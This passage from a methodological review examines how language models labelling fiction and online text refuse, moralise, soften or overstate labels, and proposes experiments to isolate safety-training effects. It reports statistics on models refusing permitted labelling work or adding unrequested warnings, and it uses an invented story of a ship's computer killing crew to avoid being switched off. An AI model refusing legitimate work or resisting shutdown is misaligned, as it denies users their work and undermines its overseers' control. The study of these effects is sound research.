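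Im and colleagues suggest that one dataset drew the most refusals because it names so many social groups. Across all three datasets, texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data overall, and texts about religion 1.49 times. If the pattern extends to fiction, a story about an AI that persecutes a religious minority may be more likely to trigger a refusal than one about an AI that kills its crew. The refusal rates include answers with unrequested moralising, so they are higher than rates of full refusals alone. The judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, agreed with the human consensus 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74.

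Campbell and colleagues found that refusal rates varied similarly by subject when they gave 2024 models cyber-defence requests. The models refused 34% of requests to analyse malware and none to analyse system logs. Across all requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% and GPT-4o refused 10.2%. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%, so Llama models are not always the strictest.

Refusals were uncommon in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, where nine models edited short texts on contested subjects such as abortion and gun control. Refusal rates ranged from 0.32% to 8.89% when the models were asked to improve an existing social-media post, and from 0.07% to 1.11% when they were asked to turn a one-sentence argument into a post. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused most often in both tasks.

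A Llama model classified each output as a refusal or not. The researchers ran it twice on each output and counted a refusal if either run detected one, so they were more likely to overcount than to undercount. But they also began most models' answers with the words "Final post:", which may have discouraged refusals. They couldn't do this with models that reason before answering, which include gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen models. The Qwen models hardly ever refused, so the opening words can't fully explain the differences in refusal rates.

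One of the nine models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the larger of the two that read the interviews with gun violence survivors. In the nine-model study, it refused 0.56% of the requests to improve a post and 0.41% of the requests to draft one. Zhu and colleagues' 44% is an average across both of their models, and the two research teams counted refusals differently, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap. Most of it probably comes from the material, since the survivors describe being shot, while a tweet against gun control mentions guns.

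There is very little evidence on models released in 2026. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, one of the nine editing models, refused 0.45% of the improvements and 0.86% of the drafts. The closest result for labelling itself is still Claude Sonnet 5's failure to sort some responses for Maskey and colleagues, who don't report a rate.

### Discussing restricted books

Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) tested fiction directly in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, but didn't give the models any of it to read. They chose 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict, including *Lolita*, *Beloved* and *1984*, and 200 with no such record. They asked six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17 questions about each book. For example, they asked for a summary and whether a 14-year-old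 should read the book.

The models refused 30 times in 40,800 responses (0.07%), and 27 of these refusals concerned restricted books. DeepSeek-V3 refused most often, with 10 refusals in 3,400 responses about restricted books, while Grok 4.1 Fast never refused to discuss one. Yu and colleagues identified refusals by phrase matching and checked a 10% sample of their annotations by hand, with 94% agreement. At the reported rate, such a sample would contain only about three refusals, so the check provides almost no evidence of how well they detected refusals. Even a rate ten times higher would be under 1%.

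Warnings were far more common than refusals. Phrases such as "mature content" and "contains adult themes" appeared in 44.6% of responses about restricted books and 33.3% of responses about the others. The gap appeared in all six models, ranging from 8 percentage points for Claude to 15 for Gemini. Yu and colleagues conclude that models now respond to sensitive but legal material with warnings instead of refusals.

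That is probably right about refusals, but the evidence on warnings is harder to interpret. "Contains adult themes" is a warning in a plot summary, but it is the correct answer when a parent asks whether a book suits a teenager. The gap also depended on the question, reaching 19 points when the researchers asked for a library catalogue note on why a book "has been challenged or restricted", wording that implies there is something to warn about. When they asked for the most explicit scenes, the models gave slightly more warnings about the unrestricted books.

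Yu and colleagues also argue that the models exaggerate a real difference between the two groups, but their figures show a smaller difference in the models' responses than in the books. They estimate that about 65% of the restricted books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the others, a gap of 60 points. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of responses about restricted books and 44.5% of responses about the others, a gap of 43 points. The models seem to have brought it up too often for both groups, especially for the unrestricted books, but this is uncertain because a response assuring a parent that a book has no sexual content may count as a mention.

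The models mentioned violence in most responses, 76% of those about restricted books and 86% of those about the others, which include many classics. A model asked about a famous novel with a murderous computer would very likely discuss the murders. Labelling is a different task because the model has to read the murder scene itself, often in an obscure story that it doesn't recall from training.

### Which result applies to stories about AI

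| Source | Models | Text in the request | Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Two small Llama models | Interviews about gun violence | List the themes | 44% on average |
| Im and colleagues | Nine small or mid-sized models | Hate speech | Rewrite politely | 3% to 32%, including moralising |
| Campbell and colleagues | Three large models from 2024 | Mostly none | Help defend a network | 12% |
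| *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* | Nine models, one from 2026 | Posts and arguments on contested subjects | Write or improve a post | 0.07% to 9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Six commercial models | Title and author only | Discuss the book | 0.07% |

Labelling the interviews is the most similar task to labelling a story about a rogue AI, because in both cases the model reads a narrative in which people get hurt and returns short descriptions of what it contains. Rewriting hate speech is less similar, because the model has to produce a new version of the harmful text. The restricted books are fiction, and the models that discussed them are closer to what a researcher would use today, but the requests did not include the violent passages.

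The 44% refusal rate probably doesn't carry over to fiction about AI. The interviews contain slurs and frank talk about sex, which many stories about AI lack, and they describe real victims. Current models are also much more capable than the two Zhu and colleagues tested. A refusal rate of a few per cent or less seems more likely for a recent commercial model labelling ordinary published fiction, with higher rates for the most graphic stories. This is a guess based on similar tasks, and the results for Mixtral show that the refusal rate on one set of texts can be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

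A pilot run would show roughly how often a particular model refuses to label stories from a particular corpus. If the model labels 300 randomly chosen stories without refusing any, the researcher can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 1%. The model could still refuse many of the stories in a small, very violent subset, so the pilot should include a separate batch of the grimmest ones.

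## How labels shift when the model does answer

In a pilot run on all 300 stories, the model rarely refuses, but some of its labels may still be wrong. It may have softened a label, by calling the killings on the ore carrier "conflict", or overstated one, by calling a rescue robot hostile, and the program would store either label like any other. The most careful measurements of softening come from paraphrases of offensive sentences, and most of the evidence on overstatement comes from online comments. Both kinds of text are fairly different from a story about a murderous computer.

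### Milder paraphrases

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model tones down offensive text without being asked. They collected 599 expressions, many of them slurs, from slang dictionaries and similar sources, and found 23,347 sentences containing them in a large corpus of English web pages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each sentence three times, with no guidance on style or content. Only 232 of the 70,041 outputs (0.3%) were direct refusals, so counting refusals alone would have revealed almost no problem.

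Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 2,269 originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. They used a four-step scale: 1 for formal or polite, 2 for informal, 3 for derogatory and 4 for taboo. Ferrara and colleagues call a sentence's place on this scale its sensitivity. For originals at level *c*, the average sensitivity shift is

Δ(*c*) = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *c*)

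where *N* is the number of paraphrases of those originals, *p* is the level of each paraphrase, and the sum runs over all *N* of them. Suppose that three taboo sentences have one paraphrase each, at levels 2, 2 and 4. The differences are −2, −2 and 0, so the average shift is −4/3, or about −1.3. A negative number means that the paraphrases are milder.

| Level of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases at the same level |
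|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal (2) | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory (3) | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo (4) | −1.7 | 15.6% |

Derogatory sentences moved down by almost one step and taboo sentences by nearly two. About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) became merely informal.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the paraphrases were no milder. A taboo sentence can't be rated any higher, and if an expert rated an ordinary sentence as taboo by mistake, its paraphrase would probably be rated lower. But rating errors alone should move about as many sentences up the scale as down, and a statistical test ruled out such an even split, so the softening is real. Whether it is excessive is harder to tell, because nobody paraphrased the same sentences by hand for comparison. Most people would probably also drop a slur if they had to rephrase a sentence containing one.

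The scale also measures offensive wording, which is different from the events a sentence describes. One original addressed the reader with a homophobic slur and then asked, in vulgar terms, about the risk of HIV from oral sex. The paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual" or dropped it, but all kept the question. If a model paraphrased the captain's account of the deaths on the engine deck in the same way, it might cut her swearing but keep the killings, and the hostile-AI label would not change. The label for the story's attitude would be more likely to change, because it depends on words like "murder".

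### Summarising before labelling

Labellers don't normally paraphrase, so the result matters most for pipelines in which one model summarises each story and another labels the summary. This is a tempting way to save money on a corpus of long novels. But a summary omits details as well as rewording them, so it can leave out a killing as well as the swearing. The table follows the story of the ship's computer through an invented pipeline of this kind.

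| Stage | Text | What a labeller could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's account | "It sealed the engine deck and cut off the air. Two people died. I call that murder." | Deliberate harm, which the narrator condemns |
| Chapter summary | "The computer suffocates the crew on the engine deck to stop them switching it off." | Deliberate harm, with no clear attitude |
| Summary of the whole story | "Facing replacement, the computer endangers the crew until the captain regains control." | Danger or conflict, with no clear intent |

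The label changes at the last step. Unlike "suffocates the crew", which describes a killing, "endangers the crew" could describe a faulty valve. A labeller that sees only the final sentence might reasonably choose "conflict between crew and ship" and leave the deliberate-harm field empty. Those choices fit that sentence, so a researcher who tested only the labelling step would find nothing wrong.

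A summary can hide who caused a death through grammar alone. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses news summaries that obscure the role of the police in a shooting, for instance through the passive voice, and proposes "police officers shot and killed him" as a better version. A summary of the ore carrier story could likewise leave out the computer while remaining accurate, as in "Two engineers died when the engine deck lost its air." The police example shows what to look for in a summary, but not how often models write this way.

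Some models openly offer a softened text. When Dai and colleagues asked models for the exact text of Wikipedia pages, one common evasion was a condensed version in "neutral" language. GPT-5 sometimes offered to repeat a page without the graphic parts. In the story of the ship's computer, the graphic parts are the evidence for the label. A person reading the reply would notice the offer, but a pipeline might pass the shortened text to the next step as an ordinary summary.

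The closest test of summarising before labelling used news articles. In *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a research competition, GPT-4o decided whether an article portrayed a named person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. It was right 93% of the time when it read the full article. Accuracy fell to 69% when it read a summary by a model told to be neutral, and telling GPT-4o to act as an expert raised this only to 73%. When the summarising model was told to preserve the article's framing, accuracy was 95%.

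The drop of 24 points is large, and "antagonist" is fairly close in meaning to "hostile AI". But the correct answers in this test recorded how the article portrayed someone, which a neutral summary removes. An article can make a philanthropist look like a villain through loaded words alone. If a computer in a story cuts off the air, that is a hostile act however the narrator describes it, and a neutral summary could still report it. Summarising would probably harm the attitude label more than the labels for deception or deliberate harm. The 95% figure is more useful for designing a pipeline, since it suggests that summarising does little damage when the summariser is told to keep what the labeller needs.

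*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) also found that summaries don't always damage labels. Its models judged how well documents answered a search query, from either the full document or a short summary. Summaries changed GPT-4o's labels only mildly and improved its agreement with human judges. Llama 3.1 8B was less stable, and summaries made it call more documents irrelevant in one collection and fewer in another. A researcher would therefore need to test the model and corpus they plan to use, especially since relevance to a query is a much less sensitive subject than murder and these results may not carry over to dark fiction.

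### Summaries that sharpen

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries written by people. It often found that the models' summaries more frequently contained framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission that steers the reader's interpretation. Framing could make a story's computer look worse as easily as better, so the paraphrases don't show that models soften everything they rewrite.

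In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), four models summarised news interviews and shifted the tone in both directions. Between 7.3% and 8.6% of the summaries turned a neutral interview negative, and a similar or slightly higher share, at least 8.9%, turned a negative interview neutral. With Amazon product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 21.2% of the summaries by one small model, Phi-3-mini. A tendency to remove unpleasantness would not by itself explain why praise for products was toned down.

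Models can make a text both more positive and more negative when they revise it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) counted emotional words in essays before and after models revised them. Positive language rose by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while both changed little when people revised the same essays. Word counts are a crude measure, because "not afraid" still adds a word associated with fear. Even so, the result is evidence against a general tendency for models to make text blander.

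Most likely, models tone down slurs and vulgarity fairly reliably, and how they change the rest of a text depends on the text and the instruction. Ferrara and colleagues chose sentences that contained offensive expressions. A story about a ship's computer may contain two killings and no slurs, so the effect they found may not be the same size there. A summary of that story could leave out a suffocation because it is gruesome, or open with it because it is the most dramatic event in the plot.

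### Softened labels without a summary

A labeller that reads the original text can still give a softened label. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) measured this in three open 7-billion-parameter models, which labelled 500 tweets for hate speech and 860 for offensive language. The table compares the models' labels with the human labels that came with the tweets.

| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
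|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr's labels for offensive language are a clear case of softening. The model missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets and hardly ever flagged a harmless one. If it applied the label "hostile AI" the same way, a corpus full of stories about murderous AIs would appear to contain relatively few hostile ones. The three models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so Kotte doesn't claim that the training explains the pattern.

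Kotte also found a drift towards neutral labels. The same models judged whether 280 tweets about abortion were against it, in favour of it or neither. Human labellers marked 67.5% as against, while Zephyr marked 27.9% and the other two models each marked 43.9%. Random mistakes would produce part of this shortfall, because they shrink a category that holds two-thirds of the tweets. But the neutral category gained most of the difference, and random mistakes would not favour it. A model with this tendency might label the captain's attitude to the computer as neutral, even though she calls the deaths murder.

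Ferrara and colleagues had six open models rate their sentences on the same four-step scale that the experts used. The models agreed with the experts on only 35% to 52% of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B did especially badly on taboo sentences, with an F1 score of 0.05 out of 1. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Phi 3.5, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 often gave an original and its paraphrase the same rating even when the experts saw a clear difference. A researcher who uses one of these models to check whether a summary has softened a story could easily miss the change.

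All of these are small models from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models would very probably do better. How much better is unclear, because nobody seems to have run the same tests on them.

Softened readings of villains would be more direct evidence, but the research so far has studied how models write villains rather than how they recognise them. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play villainous characters poorly, and argues that safety training makes fictional deceit, selfishness and cruelty less convincing. A model that plays villains poorly may still recognise them. The nearest thing to a softened reading of a fictional AI is still the "utilitarian calculation" that a model found in *Artemis* in the work of Sermanet and colleagues, but the model may have misremembered the story.

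### The loyal robot at the massacre

Overstatement is the opposite error, and one study has observed something like it in fiction. For *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, Suslov and Hashimoto (2026) took one random sentence from each of 10,889 novels on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They had Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, score the sentiment of each sentence from 1 (most negative) to 10 (most positive). They noticed that it gave disproportionately negative scores to sentences about violence, death or crime, even when the narrative context was positive or contradicted a negative reading.

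A hypothetical story about a robot that serves a farming colony shows how this could affect a label. Raiders attack at night and kill forty people. The robot hides six children in a grain store, tells the raiders that the store is empty, and holds the door shut until they leave. Then it spends hours treating the wounded. The scene ends with the sentence "At dawn it walked out among the bodies, its arms red to the elbow."

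A human reader can easily label this story correctly. The robot lies, so the story contains deception by an AI. The hostile-AI label doesn't apply, because the robot doesn't harm anyone or act to save itself, and everything it does serves the colonists. The story plainly presents the robot as admirable.

Out of context, though, the last sentence could describe a killer. A model that scores it alone will probably give it a 1 or a 2, and most of the sentences around it will score almost as low. Those scores are a reasonable measure of the scene's mood, since forty people have just died. But it is a mistake to treat the mood of the sentences that mention the robot as a measure of how the story portrays the robot. A labeller can make the same mistake without sentiment scores by reading the whole scene, noticing a robot, a lie and many deaths, and labelling it "hostile AI". A prompt that defines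 the label by the robot's own conduct should help, if the model follows the definition.

Suslov and Hashimoto's observation is limited evidence of bias. They mention it among their study's limitations and don't count how often it happened. Their program sent Gemma each sentence on its own, so if the positive context was in the next sentence, Gemma couldn't have taken it into account, and a low score was reasonable. Low scores would show a real bias only on sentences that contain both the negative event and its positive context, such as one in which a soldier dies to save a child.

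Their other figures don't settle the matter. Gemma gave 23% of the sentences a score from 1 to 3 and 19% a score from 7 to 10, so its labels didn't lean heavily negative overall. The researchers also compared its scores with those of two human annotators on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. On the 305 sentences that the humans found clearly positive or negative, Gemma's scores differed from theirs by 1.1 points on average, but that average doesn't show whether Gemma's scores were too high or too low.

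Even so, the amount of context a labeller sees matters well beyond this study. Johnson and colleagues, who also used Gemma 4 31B, labelled passages from the Dolma corpus that were only three sentences long. They asked how central conflict was to each passage. A labeller can answer that without identifying a villain, but a question about hostile AI requires identifying one, and the last three sentences of the massacre scene might not show who it is.

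### Harsh labels for harmless comments

The numbers are firmer for online comments, because researchers can compare a model's labels with those of human raters. In Kotte's test, Mistral and Qwen2.5 caught nearly all the hateful tweets, but Mistral also labelled 60.4% of the harmless tweets as hate speech, and Qwen2.5 labelled 53.3%.

Alarming words are part of the cause. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven models on comments that human raters considered harmless. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without. Larger models generally made fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones from the same group. The loyal robot's story is full of blood and bodies, so on this evidence it should be more likely to be wrongly flagged than a story about a robot that helps with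 the harvest.

But about half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments with no offensive terms, partly because such comments were far more common. GPT-3.5 Turbo even flagged the comment "Yes you are."

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were filling in missing context. They asked three models to describe who had probably written a comment and in what situation, then compared the descriptions for comments the model had wrongly flagged with those for comments it had correctly passed. The descriptions for flagged comments more often involved debate, conspiracy and politics. A description produced on request may not reflect what influenced the original label, so the researchers also put short topic cues before comments. The cues changed how often the models wrongly flagged comments, which is better evidence that topic associations affect the label.

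This could be a serious problem for fiction about AI, where the most familiar plot is the robot uprising. Given a scene of a robot standing among corpses, a model may label it an uprising even when the text describes something else. No one has tested this, and a full story provides much more context than a three-word comment. The risk should be highest for short extracts and for summaries that say little about who did what.

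Newer models still have this problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often.

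People say "you" more when they quarrel, so the word is a reasonable sign that a comment is hostile. Haiku relies on it too much, as another model might rely too much on blood as a sign that a robot is dangerous. It is doubtful that "you" itself affects labels on fiction, because Haiku over-flagged the word on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in dialogues between people and chatbots, which are more like a crew talking to its ship's AI.

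### Two errors and a correct average

A single run can easily contain both softening and overstatement, because they affect different stories. Softening can only happen to a story that deserves a harsh label, such as the one about the ship's computer, and overstatement to one that deserves a mild label, such as the one about the loyal robot. The two errors can also arise at different stages of a pipeline. The summariser might cut the deaths on the ore carrier as too graphic, then reduce the other story to "A robot emerges from a massacre at a farming colony", which leads the labeller to treat the robot as the killer.

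When a model makes both errors about equally often, its total comes out right. According to the human labels, 43.0% of the 500 tweets were hateful, and Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0%. But Zephyr missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of its labels were wrong.

The arithmetic shows why this is luck. Let θ be the true share of hateful tweets, *r* the share of them that the labeller catches, and *f* the share of the other tweets that it wrongly flags. Then

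measured share = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

The measured share equals the true share, θ, only when θ = *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*). For Zephyr, *f* is 0.239 and 1 − *r* is 0.316, so the two shares match when θ is 0.239 / 0.555, or 43%, which happens to be the share of hateful tweets in the benchmark.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that a labeller with fixed error rates overstates the truth below this balance point and understates it above. If only 10% of the tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label 28% as hateful. If 80% were, it would label about 60%. As with rare refusals, false alarms outnumber missed cases when the category is rare. Stories with a hostile AI are presumably a small minority in most collections of fiction, so even a modest tendency to label friendly AIs as hostile could outweigh a strong tendency to miss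 hostile ones.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 stories, of which 100 show a hostile AI. The labeller misses 30 of these and wrongly flags 30 (only 3.3%) of the other 900. The errors cancel out in the total, so the share of stories flagged is the correct 10%. But 30 of the 100 flagged stories don't belong there, and the ore carrier may be among the 30 that are missing. To detect these errors, someone has to read a sample of the flagged stories and a sample of the rest, and count the mistakes in each separately.

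## Telling safety effects from ordinary disagreement about stories

Counting a labeller's mistakes doesn't show what caused them. If a model labels the loyal robot "hostile AI", safety training may have made it more likely to treat violence as hostility. But the model may also have misread who killed whom, or the instructions may have left unclear whether lying to raiders counts against a robot. A base model or a human could make the same mistake for either of those last two reasons. Even Gemma's low scores for violent sentences may only be due to missing context.

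### Mistakes that people make too

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why people disagree when they label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. They may misunderstand the task, work from a vague definition of safety, or hold different values. Better instructions help with misunderstandings and a clearer definition helps with vagueness, but differences in values require a decision about whose judgement to use.

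Oesterling and colleagues' example of a misunderstood task closely resembles the mistake about the loyal robot. In a dataset of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, the raters had to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some consistently marked a conversation as unsafe when the user had behaved badly and the chatbot had responded safely. This is an interpretation, which they inferred by fitting simple rules to each rater's labels. Still, it suggests that people also label a character based on the violence around it.

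Vague definitions can make a model seem to soften its labels. *Too Good to be Bad* had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort fictional characters into four moral levels, the lowest of which was for malicious characters who actively try to harm others. The computer on the ore carrier kills two people to avoid being switched off. Careful readers could disagree about whether that is malicious, so a model that chose a milder level wouldn't necessarily be softening its label. The hostile-AI label is similarly vague because it depends on whom the AI should serve, which is unclear when a prison ship's computer kills the torturers who run the ship.

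Some stories are ambiguous under any definition. If the captain never learned whether the computer cut off the air or a valve failed, "deliberate harm" and "unclear" would both be reasonable labels.

### Eleven Korean stories about artificial beings

The closest study of AI characters is Jang and Jung's *Evaluating LLM Performance in Character Analysis* (2024). They chose 11 prize-winning Korean science fiction stories whose main characters include an AI judge, an android that assists with euthanasia and the artificial persona of a spaceship's main computer. Five people experienced in Korean literature read the stories in full, marked every expression that described something an artificial being did or thought, and gave each expression one of eight labels: communication, sensory act, motion, body change, emotion, cognition, judgement or miscellaneous.

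The annotators often disagreed. When Jang and Jung compared the labels that two people had given to each sentence, agreement averaged 42.6% and ranged from 7.5% to 67.2% between pairs. Their second measure compared the marked spans and gave half credit for partial matches:

score = 100 × (perfect matches + 0.5 × partial matches) / (perfect + partial + non-matches)

The average was 53.3%. Jang and Jung treat the disagreement as a normal part of reading literature. They had told the annotators to aim for consistency in their own work rather than a single correct answer.

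Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then did the same task on pieces of about 5,000 Korean characters. Each model did it once with only the guidelines and once with seven examples.

| Model | Examples | Spans marked | Spans overlapping a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 1,613 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Seven | 1,270 | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 2,917 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | Seven | 2,775 | 47% |

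Where a model's span overlapped a human's, the labels matched in more than 65% of cases and often in more than 80%. Jang and Jung conclude that the models approach human performance at classifying actions, but the comparison favours the models. A model got credit for matching any one of the five annotators, while the human scores come from comparing two people at a time. If each annotator had an independent 40% chance of agreeing with a model, at least one of the five would agree 92% of the time. Real annotators aren't independent, so the advantage is smaller, but probably still large.

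The models' errors are more useful than their scores for telling safety effects from ordinary disagreement. In the three stories with notably few matches, most of the unmatched spans described human characters whom the models had apparently mistaken for the artificial being. The models also sometimes mistook things done to an artificial being for things it did. In a darker story, either error could lead a model to blame the ship's computer for a killing by a mutineer, even if safety training had no effect.

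Some of the disagreement was about interpretation. The annotators tended to label expressions such as "upload" and "transfer data" as motion or sensory act, while the models labeled them as cognition. Claude also used "miscellaneous" more than the annotators did, although the instructions discouraged it. Jang and Jung suggest that Claude was being cautious about ambiguous actions. In a study of violent stories, researchers could easily mistake the same habit for an effect of safety training.

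Jang and Jung don't report any refusals. Claude marked 81 and 85 spans in its two runs on the euthanasia story, compared with an average of 147 for the annotators, so it didn't refuse the whole story. It fell short by about the same proportion on a story about an AI that assists multicultural families, with 47 and 46 spans against 86, so the subject of euthanasia probably didn't cause the shortfall. Claude could still have refused one piece of a story, because these totals wouldn't clearly show it.

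None of the eight labels concerns malice. "Motion", for example, applies whether a robot is carrying a child to safety or strangling one. Both models also date from 2024, and a current model would probably keep better track of the characters. The disagreement among people is less likely to have changed, and it arose even though the labels didn't require them to judge whether a machine was evil.

### Other machine-labelled characters

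Agreement looks much higher when the question is simpler or the check is easier to pass. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), a model sorted fictional character profiles into moral and immoral. Three graduate students labelled 20 profiles of each kind, and their majority verdict matched the model's on 90%, with a kappa of 0.80. But the evidence about a character is already in one place in a profile, while a story labeller has to find it and may have to revise its view of the character as late as the last chapter.

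The *LLM_annotate* package works from full texts. It splits a book or script into chunks, prompts a model to list what each character does and what traits those actions imply, and merges the lists when one character has several names. Its author, Hannes Rosenbusch, tried it on the script of *The Simpsons Movie* with GPT-4o, and a researcher rated 95 of 100 randomly chosen annotations as completely correct. The researcher saw each annotation before judging it, which makes agreement more likely, and the score doesn't measure what the model left out.

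Omissions can be large. For *Pride and Prejudice*, the package produced 1,981 annotations from short chunks but only 578 from whole chapters, yet samples of 50 from each showed no significant difference in accuracy. A labeller could therefore omit most of a computer's violent acts and still score very well on the ones it listed.

Rosenbusch also warns that a model may misjudge a character when the evidence is spread across a long narrative, as with Severus Snape, who seems evil in the early Harry Potter books. The package requires anyone studying a particular trait to define it and give examples of behaviour that counts for and against it. For hostile AI, the loyal robot's lie would be a good example of behaviour that doesn't count.

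Andrew Maynard's 2026 corpus, which he made with Claude, covers 169 films about AI and is closer in subject. Famous films also make labels harder to check, because a model may rely on what it remembers of the plot, or of what critics wrote about it, instead of the text it was given.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

If two careful readers agree on 80% of stories, a model that agrees with one of them on 78% is doing about as well as a person could. The same 78% would be poor if the readers agreed on 98%.

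*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. It needs at least three human labels per item, and about 100 items are often enough. The test draws three human labels for each story and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two annotators. It then replaces one of them with the model's label and measures again. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the stories, and the model passes if disagreement almost never grows by more than a set margin, which is a tenth by default. If the human readers' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

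Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. But a pass wouldn't rule out a safety effect. If only five of 100 stories are gory, a model could soften its labels on all five and still pass, so a researcher would have to test a large set of gory stories separately.

It also helps to check whether human readers agree with each other about the stories the model gets wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with people mainly on texts that also divided people, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts or instructions. A safety effect is therefore more plausible when human readers agree on a label and the model chooses a different one. The model may still have misread the story, but ambiguity is a less likely explanation.

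The choice of readers affects the ceiling, because careless readers would set it low and make a biased labeller look acceptable. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied evaluative language in TED talks in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*. They found that linguistics students didn't agree well with one another, and that the models performed best when compared with an experienced linguist. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) likewise found the highest consistency among experts.

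A second model is a poor substitute for human readers. In the astronomy study *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items. Their kappa was 0.60, about three times that of the human readers, but each model's kappa with a team of professionals was 0.21. Two safety-trained models could agree that the ship's computer was merely in "conflict" with its crew because they share a bias.

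### An experiment to isolate safety training

No published study seems to have separated these causes for stories about AI, but the experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. It needs new stories, so that no model can answer from memory. The AI should be hostile in half of them, like the ship's computer, and harmless in the rest, like the loyal robot, so that the experiment can detect both softening and overstatement.

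The obvious test is to compare a base model with its released, safety-trained version. If both make the same mistake on the same story, safety training probably isn't the cause. If only the released version makes it, the cause could be safety training or any other part of the later training. Instruction training changes how well a model follows a definition, and training on reasoning problems may change how it weighs evidence. Different prompts can also confound the comparison. A base model usually needs several labelled examples to continue from, while the released version can work from an instruction, so both should get the same examples.

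A cleaner design starts with one base model and trains two copies to follow instructions, adding safety examples to only one. The other copy should get extra ordinary examples so that both receive the same amount of training. This is practical, since Kim and Kim's refusal experiments needed fewer than 1,300 examples per model. The main weakness is that a few hundred safety examples may be a poor imitation of a commercial developer's safety training, so finding no difference between the copies would be weak evidence about commercial models.

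Each story needs a plain version and a gory version with the same events. For example, the plain version says only that two engineers suffocate, while the gory version describes their faces and hands as the air runs out. Both versions should get the same hostile-AI label.

Let *L* be the share of hostile stories that a model labels hostile. The effect of safety training on its response to gore is

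(*L* for gory − *L* for plain, with safety examples) − (*L* for gory − *L* for plain, without them)

Suppose the copy with safety examples labels 85% of the plain versions and 70% of the gory ones as hostile, while the other copy labels 86% and 82%. Gore lowers the first copy's rate by 15 points and the second's by 4, so the estimated effect of the safety examples is 11 points of softening. The 4-point drop common to both copies could come from longer passages or more distracting detail. The same calculation on the harmless stories would measure overstatement.

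The editing could spoil this comparison by introducing a real difference between the stories. For example, a long description of suffering may make the computer seem crueller. Asking a model to write the versions is also risky. When Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o edit unsafe passages so that a labeller would consider them safe, it sometimes just added a note that the text was fictional. A person should therefore check every pair.

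**Matched villains.** A third set of stories would replace the ship's computer with a human officer who controls the air supply. The hostile-AI label can't apply to a person, so the question for both versions would be "Does this character deliberately harm the crew?" If the answers differed between versions, that would show that the kind of villain affects the label. Comparing the two copies of the model would show whether safety training adds to the difference.

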